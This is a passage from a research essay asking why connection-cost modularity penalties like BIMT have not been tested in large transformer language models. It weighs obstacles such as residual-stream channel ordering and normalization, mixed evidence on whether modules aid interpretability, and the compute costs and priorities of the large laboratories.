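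No one has measured how much the best ordering of channels differs between the layers of a trained language model. If the layers mostly use the same groups of channels, they can share an ordering with little loss, and a module becomes a column that runs through the whole model. If each layer combines the channels differently, many connections will stay long, or the penalty will remove combinations that the model's performance depends on.

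The channels of a large model can at least be reordered without changing its outputs. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, randomly reordered the residual channels of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and made the matching change in every layer. In the models that use RMSNorm, Sweeney also flipped the signs of some channels. The models' raw outputs changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error.

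Sweeney also found that models trained further from the same base model usually keep their channels in the same roles. Between 96.2% and 100% of channels matched across several versions of Qwen2.5 and models derived from it. An ordering chosen for an existing model might therefore stay useful during further training. However, a connection-cost penalty could rearrange the channels more than ordinary training does.

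### Free travel between layers

A transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream, and a skip connection carries the existing contents forward unchanged. The skip connection has a fixed weight of 1 from each channel to itself. Since this weight isn't trainable, BIMT doesn't penalize it.

In a transformer, the number of layers between two neurons therefore adds nothing to the connection cost. Suppose a neuron in layer 1 sends a signal to a neuron in layer 80. In a plain network with weights of size 1 and layers one unit apart, the signal needs at least 79 connections, for a connection cost of at least 79. In a transformer, the first neuron writes to a channel and the second reads from it, so the cost can be as low as 2, the same as if the second neuron were in layer 2.

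Because of this, vertical distance in a BIMT diagram has little meaning for a transformer, and a module can have parts in any layers. An investigator who found one part in layer 10 would have no reason to look for the next in layer 11. Modules can still form across the width of the model.

Charging a fixed amount for each skip connection wouldn't help, because training can't change the weight and so can't avoid the charge. A penalty could instead charge for the use that layers make of a channel. Number the attention and MLP blocks in order. Let u be the total absolute size of the weights with which a block writes to a channel, and v the total size of those with which a block reads from it. Then a possible penalty is

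depth cost = Σ_c Σ_{l<m} (m − l) · u_{l,c} · v_{m,c}

where c runs over the channels, l is the block that writes and m is a later block that reads. A channel that block 10 writes to and only block 11 reads from would cost little, while one that carries information from block 1 to block 160 would cost 159 times as much for the same weights. For the 80-layer model, the sum has about 100 million terms, which is negligible beside the rest of a training step.

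This is an untested sketch. It would penalize a long path even if a block in between had erased the information. It could also make training harder, since skip connections help deep networks learn by giving the gradient a direct route to the early layers.

### The normalization problem

Before each attention or MLP block, a standard transformer normalizes the residual stream to keep its values in a stable range. LayerNorm does this by subtracting the mean across channels, dividing by the standard deviation, and multiplying each channel by a trained gain. Liu and colleagues write that normalizing features "contradicts the goal of sparsity". Removing LayerNorm worked in their two-layer model, and they left a more principled solution to future work.

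Suppose four channels of the stream hold (4, 0, 0, 0). LayerNorm turns them into about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), so the three channels that were zero now carry a signal. RMSNorm, a simpler method that many recent models use, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the average, which gives (2, 0, 0, 0). Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm for their weight-sparse models because it keeps zeros at zero. It also let them merge the gains into the neighboring weight matrices without adding nonzero weights.

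RMSNorm still lets every channel affect every other, because they share a divisor. If one module writes very large numbers to the stream, the other modules' signals shrink. But the divisor is a single number per token, and it carries far less information than a matrix of connections.

Either kind of normalization also lets training reduce a connection cost without shortening or removing any connection. If training halves all the weights that write to the stream, the next normalization restores the original scale, and the predictions stay almost exactly the same. If it then doubles the gains, it can halve the weights that read from the stream too, and the connection cost falls by half.

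Merging the gains into the matrices would close half of this loophole, and keeping the sum of squared weights in each matrix constant during training would close the rest. The penalty would still favor sparse matrices, because spreading the same sum of squares over more weights increases the sum of their absolute values. For example, two weights of 0.71 have nearly the same sum of squares as one weight of 1, but their absolute values add up to 1.42 instead of 1.

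Removing normalization may also be more practical than it seemed in 2023. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed every LayerNorm layer from all the GPT-2 models. This raised the loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, by only 0.03 nats. They note that LayerNorm makes the parts of a model more interconnected, which is the same difficulty that BIMT faces. The models had already learned language with LayerNorm, so the result doesn't show that a large model could train without it from the beginning. It would suit Liu and colleagues' other suggestion of applying BIMT to an existing model.

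### Obstacles of design or of principle

Two earlier projects avoided the residual stream, but neither solution suits a connection cost. In one, TopoLM, Rathi and colleagues gave each grid its own random layout and calculated the spatial loss on each block's output before adding that output to the stream.

Giving each layer its own random layout would undermine a connection cost, because information could cross the layout without penalty just by moving up a layer. A channel would have one position when layer 1 wrote to it and another, on average a third of the row away, when layer 2 read from it. Random layouts would also be unnecessary. They kept TopoLM from copying one pattern through its layers, but a connection cost depends on each matrix's own connections, so repeating another layer's pattern would not reduce it.

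Golechha and colleagues applied their clusterability loss only to the MLP matrices when they trained GPT-2 and Pythia. This avoids the rules for attention heads, but in a standard transformer the attention matrices hold a third of each layer's weights, and information can still pass between modules through them. They also point out that a module spanning several matrices needs matching clusters where one matrix meets the next. In a transformer, this again means that all layers must group the channels in the same way.

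Their smallest transformer, a one-layer model that learned modular addition, is better evidence that attention can be modular. They made every component completely clusterable, and the model still solved the task. But a one-layer model has no other layers that could require a different channel order, so the experiment doesn't test the main difficulty.

Most of the obstacles can be avoided by design. Exchanging coordinates avoids the limits on swaps, and RMSNorm with a fixed weight scale deals with most of the normalization problem. But any model with a residual stream has the shared ordering. A connection cost can still be applied to such a model, but the ordering limits how short the connections can become, and that limit might be mild or severe.

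A first experiment could also avoid some of the obstacles by using the design of GPT-2, which has neither rotary position embeddings nor shared key heads. TopoLM follows this design. The researcher would still have to choose a layout for the channels, decide whether the connection cost should count distance between layers, and replace or adapt LayerNorm. Those choices could affect how well the penalty works, but making them takes too little effort to explain why no one has published an attempt.

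## The fourth explanation: the modules do not make models easier to understand

A connection-cost penalty usually makes a model's predictions a little worse, so even if a first attempt were cheap, there would be little reason to train a large model this way unless the modules made it easier to study. There is little evidence that they do. Researchers have looked in small image networks and a few language models, and have mostly found smaller circuits, with little sign that each module does a recognizable job.

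### Rewarding separate modules

The clusterability study provides the most direct evidence from language models, but its conclusion changed between versions. The February 2025 version, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the method splits layers into "simpler, more interpretable clusters". The later version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reports that the expected benefits did not appear. Training separated the modules, and circuits became smaller in an image network, but the modules were no more specialized than arbitrary groups of neurons.

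The formula for clusterability, the share of squared weight inside modules, is

C = Σ s_ij · w_ij² / Σ w_ij²

Here w_ij is the weight between input neuron i and output neuron j, and s_ij is 1 if both belong to the same module and 0 if they don't. Training minimizes

total loss = prediction loss − λ · Σ C

where the sum covers every matrix that the researchers want to make modular. C is 1 when the modules are completely isolated. With four equal modules, a random matrix scores about 0.25, because a quarter of its weights fall inside modules by chance.

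Golechha and colleagues first looked for modules in networks trained without this reward, using spectral clustering, a standard way to divide a graph into tightly connected groups. The best split of an image network's layer into two groups had a clusterability of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random matrix. Starting with such groups as modules gave no lasting advantage over starting with arbitrary ones, so for most experiments the researchers cut each layer into four equal blocks of neighboring neurons before training.

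They then fine-tuned GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, a model with about 70 million weights, on Wikipedia text, rewarding clusterability in the MLP matrices. Two passes through the data were enough to separate Pythia's modules almost completely, even when there were eight.

| Number of modules | Clusterability expected by chance | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
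| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With four modules, three quarters of the weights run between modules, but after fine-tuning these weights account for only about 3% of the total squared weight. A typical weight between modules is about a ninth the size of one inside a module. So the reward worked as intended on the MLPs.

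### Switching modules on and off

Golechha and colleagues ran two tests to find out what each module did. In the first, they set the activations of all the other modules to zero and checked what one module could do alone. In the second, they switched off one module and kept the rest. A module is sufficient for a task if it can do the task alone, and necessary if the network can't do the task without it.

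In a network that sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, the modules were no more specialized than equally arbitrary groups of neurons in an ordinary network. One module could recognize most ships by itself, another could recognize most trucks, and a third was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing deer. But any group of neurons will do better on some classes than on others, so a fair test of specialization needs the comparison with an ordinary network.

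The GPT-2 results are harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues tested each of the four modules alone on text samples that the intact model predicted correctly. In the main text of the February version, they write that most samples needed only one or two modules in the modular model, while many needed three or four in an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same data. But in an appendix, they explain that they counted the modules that failed alone, so a count of one means that each of the other three could make the correct prediction by itself.

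If the appendix is right, the result is evidence against specialization, because the modular model's parts had become more interchangeable. In the ordinary model, about 30% of samples had no single module that was sufficient, compared with about 1% in the modular model. Some samples may also have been so easy that the model could predict them with little contribution from its MLPs, in which case every module would count as sufficient.

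The clusterability reward allows this kind of redundancy. Four isolated modules can act as four small networks that all learn roughly the same thing, with the model adding their answers together. Clusterability is then perfect, but an investigator faces the same problem in each module.

A connection cost discourages such copies. Suppose a signal passes through one hidden neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, so the weights total 2. If four modules each supply a quarter of the same result, each copy needs two weights of 0.5, and the total is 4. When all the connections have the same length, the penalty is twice as large for four copies as for one. BIMT's network for modular addition fits this reasoning, since its accuracy collapsed when Liu and colleagues removed any one of its three modules.

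Golechha and colleagues also trained a four-module version of Google's Gemma-1B on chemistry questions, with topics ranging from naming compounds to reaction rates. They grouped the questions by meaning at two levels of detail and repeated the module tests on the modular model and an ordinary one. This experiment also did not show greater specialization in the modular model, such as one module handling organic chemistry and another reaction rates.

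### Smaller circuits

The clearest benefit in the clusterability study was smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognizing it, then measured the share of the network's weights that remained. Circuits in ordinary networks had 61% more weights on average than those in modular networks, ranging from 33% to 90% more across classes. On handwritten digits, the difference ranged from 8% to 68% and averaged about 38%.

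A smaller circuit gives an investigator less to examine. But the reward shrinks most of the weights between modules, so a modular network has fewer strong connections, and this sparsity could account for much of the difference in circuit size. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers were not divided into modules, yet their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models.

Modularity can also narrow the search for a network's method without making the method simpler. Golechha and colleagues compared the modular one-layer transformer, which had learned modular addition, with an earlier analysis of an ordinary one. Both models represented numbers as combinations of waves and appeared to use the same algorithm. An investigator might find that algorithm faster in the modular model, but would still have to understand it.

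BIMT did better in a similar test, though only in a small network for handwritten digits. Nainani searched for circuits that detect circles and straight lines in networks trained in five ways, including BIMT. To find the circuits for circles, Nainani used pairs of digits such as 3 and 8, where only the 8 has closed loops. Nainani ran the network on the 3, replaced one neuron's activation with its activation from the run on the 8, and measured how much closer the output came to the output for the 8. The circuit consisted of the neurons in each layer that brought the output closest.

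The table shows how far the circuit's output was from the full network's (lower is better), the share of connections left in the circuit, and the search time.

| Training | Circles: output gap | Circles: connections left | Circles: seconds | Lines: output gap | Lines: connections left | Lines: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.4% | 93.8 | 1.33 | 1.6% | 84.5 |
| L1 with distances | 1.80 | 1.8% | 94.3 | 1.47 | 1.9% | 86.5 |
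| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 3.7% | 94.8 | 1.69 | 4.2% | 86.9 |
| L1 alone | 2.34 | 4.5% | 94.3 | 1.38 | 4.4% | 86.1 |
| No regularization | 8.94 | 14% | 95.4 | 7.12 | 14% | 86.5 |

BIMT's circuits kept about a third as many connections as those from L1 alone. Most of this reduction came from the distance penalty, and swaps added little. Its circuits also matched the full network's output clearly better than L1's on circles, but on lines the difference was well within the margin of error. The circle circuit was 97.0% accurate on its two digits with BIMT and 96.1% with L1.

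Nainani concludes that BIMT makes circuit discovery significantly more efficient, but the search was only about 2% faster than in the unregularized network. The large gap between regularized and unregularized networks may also arise partly because smaller weights tend to produce smaller outputs, and therefore smaller differences between outputs.

The experiment did not test whether anyone could understand the circuits better. A neuron that helps turn a 3 into an 8 might respond to a loop, or to ink on the left side of the image. Nainani also warns that training may compress a network until each remaining neuron responds to several unrelated things. Finding a small circuit would then not lead directly to an interpretable module.

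### Influential neurons with mixed meanings

Ranka and colleagues found that mixture of meanings in image transformers with a topographic penalty. They trained nine models on about 127,000 images from 100 classes, using three penalty strengths and three random starting points for each. To measure how selective a neuron was, they calculated

M = (H_max − H) / H_max

where H is the entropy of the neuron's activation across the classes, a measure of how evenly it is spread, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. M is 1 if the neuron responds to a single class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them.

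The table compares this selectivity with the influence of the 16 most active units for a class, measured relative to that of 16 random units. Sixteen random units would be 10.62 grid squares apart on average.

| Penalty strength | Accuracy | Influence of the 16 units | Average distance between them | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 |
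| 1.0 | 59.6% | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 |

With the penalty, an investigator would have a better idea of where to look, but each unit would be just as hard to label.

More than half of the increase in influence appeared at the middle strength, where the units were not measurably closer together, so locality may have little to do with the increase. The increase itself is also less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the test treats 60 combinations of class and model as separate observations, though they come from only three models at each strength. When Ranka and colleagues compared the averages of those three models, the p-value was 0.08. In a smaller, four-layer transformer, the influence never exceeded 1.42 at any strength.

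Ranka and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations to see whether the penalty reduced superposition. At the highest penalty strength, the average number of active features fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134. But accuracy accounted for 72% of the variation in that average across the nine models, so the models may have used fewer features partly because they had learned less. An average of more than a thousand active features is also not sparse, and it doesn't fit the paper's description of an autoencoder limited to 32 at a time.

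### Whether a large model would find the right modules

Even if good modules would help, training might not find them. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained small networks to compute several unrelated functions at once, each with its own input. Their penalty multiplies the square of each weight by the square of the activation it carries, and does not depend on distance. It reliably split a network trained on four functions into four modules, but the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of functions.

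The network has to learn that each output depends on only one input. To rule out the others, it needs examples close enough together to show how each output changes as each input changes. When there are D inputs, Qian and colleagues estimate that this takes about

N ≈ β · D · m^D

examples, where m is the number of steps needed to cover the range of one input and β allows for noise. With m = 4 and β = 1, four functions need about 1,000 examples and eight need about 500,000. Twenty need about 22 trillion, comparable to the number of tokens used to train a large language model. Since a language model has far more than 20 abilities, the formula seems to rule out finding them all.

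Language is probably much easier to divide than this task. Every example in the experiment used all the functions at once, with inputs spread evenly over every combination. Predicting a recipe or a tax form uses only some of a model's abilities, so different texts provide partly separate evidence about those abilities. The formula also describes a learner with no initial preference for any structure. Qian and colleagues estimate that a learner that knew the correct division in advance would need only about m examples, however many functions there were.

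A connection cost has a different weakness because its penalty has to be balanced against the benefit of each connection. In a toy network, a researcher can adjust the penalty's weight, λ, until the two balance, but in a language model a single λ has to work for thousands of skills.

Suppose two circuits are equally helpful whenever the model uses them, but it uses one every 100 tokens and the other every million. The rare circuit contributes 10,000 times less to lowering the average loss, so a penalty just strong enough to tidy the common circuit would erase the rare one. Weight decay is gentler because it pulls less on a weight as the weight shrinks, while a connection cost pulls equally hard all the way to zero. Plain L1 regularization has this problem too, but a penalty that grows with distance makes it worse for rare circuits that need long connections.

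### Modules that form without a penalty

Large language models also develop functionally distinct groups of neurons on their own. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six ordinary models from four families, with 24 billion to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks in four areas that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

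Each task had pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the answer, the researchers multiplied the change in its activation between the two problems by the gradient of the model's score for one answer relative to the other. They then compared each task's top 0.1% of neurons, about 2,300 in Llama-3.1-70B.

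The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same area and 3.0% for tasks in different areas. Without area labels, a clustering algorithm largely recovered the four areas from the overlaps. Han and colleagues tested the neurons' effects directly by replacing the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative problem and measuring the loss of accuracy on other tasks.

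| Neurons replaced | Drop on tasks in the same area (percentage points) | Drop on tasks in other areas (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All areas | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The models' training did not penalize connections or reward modules. Han and colleagues suggest that specialization keeps different kinds of computation from interfering with one another and lets a model improve at one without damaging another. If modules form without a penalty, a penalty that makes predictions worse has to offer some benefit beyond producing modules.

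Locality or connection-cost penalties could produce modules with separate wiring. Han and colleagues identified neurons that matter for the same tasks, but such neurons need not be strongly connected to each other or weakly connected to the rest. The four areas share the same middle and late layers, and any neuron there can affect later neurons through the residual stream. To show that a model's social reasoning has no effect on its code, someone would still have to check an enormous number of paths, most of which would be missing in a model with isolated modules.

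A connection-cost penalty could also reveal modules that no one had thought to look for, because it doesn't need a list of abilities in advance. Han and colleagues needed 46 carefully designed tasks, and their method can't find the neurons for an ability that none of the tasks test. The penalty's modules might match the functional ones or divide the neurons differently, but no one has compared the two in a language model.

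### How much the negative results count against a penalty

The clusterability study is a weak test of what training from scratch could do, because GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma had already spread their abilities across their neurons before Golechha and colleagues divided them into modules. Fine-tuning can quickly shrink the weights between modules, but moving an ability into a single module requires much more learning. This objection applies less to the image networks, most of which were trained with the clusterability reward from the first step and still did not specialize more than ordinary networks.

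The fixed modules are a more general problem. If five neurons work together and researchers randomly divide the layer into four equal blocks, all five land in the same block only about 1 time in 256. BIMT can bring them together by swapping neurons, but training with the clusterability loss has to rebuild the computation inside one block. The clusterability loss also makes every module the same size, though grammar and chemistry may need very different numbers of neurons.

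Golechha and colleagues suggest they may have looked for specialization at the wrong granularity. A module that detects fur would help with deer, dogs and cats, so a test of ten animal and vehicle classes would make it look unspecialized. Similarly, a module in Gemma might handle numbers or negation, which appear in every branch of chemistry. BIMT's modules in toy networks corresponded to steps of a computation, and those in Soligo and colleagues' agents to directions of movement.

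Small language models may also have too few abilities to separate into modules. When Han and colleagues repeated their analysis on GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, they found a division between language and everything else but no separate areas for formal, physical and social reasoning. If the useful modules correspond to abilities that GPT-2 and Pythia-70m lack, no training method could have revealed them in those models.

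Modules have been clearly useful in other experiments. CORTEX's subject modules specialized in a 32-billion-weight model because the method linked each one to a kind of text. Qian and colleagues also tested networks whose first layers had separate modules from the start. One learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from only half of its range and, in most runs, predicted the other half correctly. Fully connected networks failed to do this. Each module had learned the correct function of its own input, up to a scale factor and a constant, so a person could read the parts of the formula directly from the network. These networks had the right division built in, so the results show that good modules are useful, but not that a penalty would find them.

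Doubts about the benefit also arose too late to explain the whole gap. Liu and colleagues introduced BIMT in May 2023. Nainani's test in January 2024 and the February 2025 version of the clusterability study both reached favorable conclusions, so for nearly two years after BIMT appeared, researchers had no discouraging result from a language model. The later findings may have reduced interest, but they concern a different kind of penalty. An inexpensive experiment with a connection cost would still have been the obvious way to test whether it did better.

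## The fifth explanation: nobody with the means has tried

Perhaps the people interested in connection-cost penalties had little hardware, and the organizations with plenty of hardware used it for other methods. Liu and colleagues worked in MIT's physics department and trained their networks on a personal computer, while Rathi and colleagues trained TopoLM on four GPUs. If this is the only reason no one has run a large experiment, the lack of one is not evidence that the penalty fails.

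A shortage of money can't be the main reason these penalties haven't been shown at language-model scale, because many university groups could afford a first test. The large laboratories, though, seem to have put their effort elsewhere.

### What the large laboratories work on

Most of the research in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a list of the company's interpretability publications, analyzes toy models or models that are already trained. One exception is a 2022 paper on a new activation function that made more neurons correspond to concepts people can understand. No entry up to November 2025 concerns a penalty on connection length.

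The team has since moved further from long-term projects. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how networks work, by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. A penalty applied from the start of training can't help anyone inspect a model already in use.

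Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made slow progress because it tracked how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, but not whether this helped with any practical task. When the team tested one such use, classifying unfamiliar kinds of data, the autoencoders mostly failed to bring the predicted improvement. The team now wants each project to have a concrete task that shows whether it is succeeding, though it doesn't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment. By this standard, a connection-cost penalty has little to recommend it so far, since no one has shown that its modules make a practical task easier in a language model.

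OpenAI has come closest to the idea. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which introduces the work of Gao and colleagues, describes training models with few connections as the "central research bet". OpenAI was willing to accept a less capable model to get one that people could understand, but it limited the number of connections, not their length. To get around the inefficiency of sparse training, it suggests either extracting sparse circuits from dense models or finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability. A connection cost might be one of those training methods, though OpenAI doesn't name any candidates.

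### What a first test would cost

These compute figures are rough estimates, not taken from any published project. Training takes 6 operations per weight for every token, so a model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 performing 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak speed, would take 83 hours, and eight would take about ten hours. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 140 billion tokens needs about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 4,100 GPU-hours, which is about three weeks on eight GPUs.

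Renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53. The cloud provider Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for H100s rented on demand, according to *GPU租赁最高涨21%* (2026), from the Chinese news site TMTPost.

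The table uses $2.95 as the current price and $4.50 as a high price. It includes the 20 small tuning runs described under the second explanation. At 1 billion weights, it covers five penalty strengths and an unpenalized model, each trained from three random starting points. At 7 billion, it covers one model with the penalty and one without.

| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.95 | Cost at $4.50 |
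|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning: 124 million weights, 10 billion tokens | 20 | 100 | $300 | $460 |
| 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 18 | 1,500 | $4,400 | $6,800 |
| 7 billion weights, 140 billion tokens | 2 | 8,200 | $24,000 | $37,000 |
| Total | 40 | 9,800 | $29,000 | $44,000 |

The first two stages alone would show how the penalty behaves in models up to eight times the size of TopoLM, for about $5,000 to $7,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because some runs would fail and new code tends to be slow. Even at three times the estimate, all 40 runs would cost between $86,000 and $132,000, the size of a modest research grant. A few months of an experienced engineer's time could easily cost as much as the basic $29,000.

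High prices don't explain the earlier years either. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, shortly after BIMT appeared. At that price, a run with 1 billion weights would have cost about $550.

Availability has been a more serious problem at times. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, when people who had GPUs were unwilling to give them up. A small group without its own hardware might have had to wait. But the shortage came almost three years after BIMT, and eight GPUs would have been enough for the whole budget.

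Small organizations have also trained or adapted models in this range. University researchers have reorganized existing language models with up to 3 billion weights, and the start-up Pathway has trained models of its own design with up to 1 billion. Another start-up trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights designed to be interpretable.

### Why a cheap experiment might still not happen

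No one has published reasons for not running this experiment, so any account of the motives is partly guesswork. For a university researcher, the computing may be easier than the rest of the work. The researcher would also have to adapt the penalty to a transformer, and either result would be hard to turn into a paper. If the penalized model predicted badly, critics could blame the layout, the normalization or the penalty's strength. If it predicted well, the researcher would still have to show that its modules helped someone understand it.

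A large laboratory could test the penalty cheaply, but adopting it might be expensive. Suppose a penalized model needs 10% more computation to predict as well as an ordinary one. The extra computation would cost about $25 in a test with 1 billion weights, and $10 million in a training run that normally costs $100 million. A laboratory that would never pay the $10 million has little reason to run the test. Tools for analyzing finished models avoid this problem, because the interpretability team can use them without making the model worse or more expensive to train.

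Developers treat a modular design differently when it saves computation, as mixture-of-experts models show. In the usual version, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small network called a router selects one or a few of them for each token. If a layer has eight experts and the router selects one, the layer has eight times as many MLP weights but does about as much arithmetic per token. The model can store more knowledge with little extra computation. GPUs can run each expert efficiently because it is an ordinary dense network, whereas they gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix.

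Many large language models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which developers had reason to adopt even if they didn't care about interpretability. The experts don't need to correspond to anything a person would recognize. A connection-cost penalty might make a model easier to understand, but until someone shows that hardware can take advantage of the missing connections, developers can expect it to worsen predictions for the same amount of computation.

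### Designs with structure built in

Researchers who want a modular language model can also build the modules into the architecture instead of penalizing connections. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) did this with five existing models of 135 million to 3 billion weights. They copied every transformer layer, including its attention, four times and added a router that sends each token to one copy. The four copies, or experts, correspond to networks in the human brain that handle language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world.

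The copies start out identical, so training has to make them different. It proceeds in three stages:

- The experts train on 3,055 examples, mostly worked solutions to reasoning problems. A language model has labeled each sentence with the expert that should process it.
- The experts' weights stay fixed while the router learns from the same examples which expert to choose.
- The whole model trains on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples, without labels for the experts.

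The specialization largely survived the third stage, even though that stage took up most of the training. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. The division was less clean on some broader tests, where several experts contributed to the same task. On reasoning benchmarks, the models matched or outperformed both ordinary models and models with the same four-way design but no specialized training. When AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the experts separate MLPs but shared attention, as in the usual mixture-of-experts design, the experts did not clearly specialize at some model sizes.

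This method gives an investigator modules with known purposes and adds little computation, though the model must store about four times as many layer weights. But the researchers chose the four purposes in advance. The experts have no positions, and nothing encourages short connections within them, so each one may be as tangled inside as an ordinary model. Still, for researchers who mainly want working modules, this method is easier than a connection-cost penalty.

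Pathway's design changes the architecture more radically. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a language model as a network of neurons that affect one another only through their direct connections. Some connection strengths come from ordinary training and then stay fixed. Others change while the model reads, and serve as its working memory. Two rules describe how this memory works:

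- If neuron i has activity X(i) and its connection to neuron j has strength σ(i, j), it adds X(i) · σ(i, j) to the input of neuron j.
- If activity Y(i) in neuron i leads to activity X(j) in neuron j, the strength σ(i, j) increases by Y(i) · X(j).

For example, if one neuron responds to "US dollar" and another becomes active just afterward, the connection between them grows stronger. Some connections responded mainly to a single subject, such as currencies, in more than one language. Only about 5% of the neurons are active at any time, according to The Decoder's *A new language model design draws inspiration from the structure of the human brain*.

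Kosowski and colleagues trained models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. These performed about as well on language and translation tasks as GPT-2-style transformers with the same number of weights and the same training data. The models' network of connections also became highly modular, although the training did not penalize connections. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the comparison doesn't show that their design can compete with current models.

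"Local" means something different here than in BIMT. A neuron in Dragon Hatchling affects only the neurons it connects to, but the neurons have no positions in space, so no connection is longer than another. The model therefore does not test a connection-cost penalty. It does show that a start-up could afford to train an unusual, brain-inspired language model with a billion weights. Pathway also had a commercial reason to train it, since it hopes the design will handle much longer texts and reasoning than transformers can.

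### What the absence of papers can tell us

Someone may have tried a connection-cost penalty in a language model without publishing the result, and outsiders can't tell an unpublished failure from an experiment no one ran. A project that began with a connection cost could also easily have ended as a topographic loss, since Rathi and colleagues treat similarity between neighboring units as a stand-in for short wiring. Or a failed attempt might be reported only as a short comparison in a paper about another method, as happened with the smooth sparsity penalty that Gao and colleagues tried.

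Large laboratories publish some failures. Kramár and others on Google DeepMind's team wrote a post about their work on sparse autoencoders, called *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes minor findings that the team doesn't expect to turn into a paper. But this openness may be unusual. When Nanda and colleagues announced their change of direction, one reader thanked them and added, "Most people pivot quietly."

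A simple calculation shows how little the absence of papers reveals. Bayes' rule says how much to believe each possibility after seeing some evidence:

new probability = starting probability × chance of the evidence / total

The total is the sum of the same product over all the possibilities, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The evidence here is that no paper has appeared. The table applies the rule to two people, one who starts out thinking that probably nobody has tried and one who suspects a hidden failure. The starting numbers are invented for illustration.

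| Possibility | Chance of no paper | Optimist: before | Optimist: after | Skeptic: before | Skeptic: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried | 100% | 60% | 68% | 30% | 37% |
| Someone tried and it failed | 80% | 20% | 18% | 50% | 49% |
| The idea became part of another method | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Someone tried and it worked | 30% | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |

The probabilities of "nobody tried" and "it failed" both end up close to where they began. The absence of papers makes a success much less likely, because people usually publish successes. But it hardly helps to distinguish a failed experiment from one that never happened, because failures usually go unpublished. On these numbers, it multiplies the odds of "nobody tried" against "it failed" by only 1.25.

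The absence of papers is stronger evidence against many failed attempts than against a few. If each failed attempt has an 80% chance of staying private, independently of the others, two would both stay private 64% of the time, but ten would all stay private only 11% of the time. One or two groups could therefore have tried the penalty and given up without anyone else knowing, but it is unlikely that many did.

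## The experiments that would tell the explanations apart

The absence of papers doesn't show whether an experiment failed and went unreported or was never run, but new training runs could tell the explanations apart. The five explanations predict different results, including for a penalized model's effective size. This is the size of the ordinary model that predicts equally well after training on the same amount of text.

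| Explanation | Loss gap | Training time | What would close the gap | Do the modules help people understand the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules leave less room for superposition | Costs a growing share of effective size as models get larger | Nearly normal | Extra width | Possibly |
| Penalties and swaps cost too much computation | Small after the same number of steps | Much longer | Faster programs or hardware | Possibly |
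| Transformers do not fit a spatial layout | Large | Nearly normal | Penalizing only the MLPs, or partitioning the residual stream | Possibly |
| The modules do not make models easier to understand | Small | Nearly normal | – | No |
| Nobody with the means has tried | Small at every size | Nearly normal | – | Yes |

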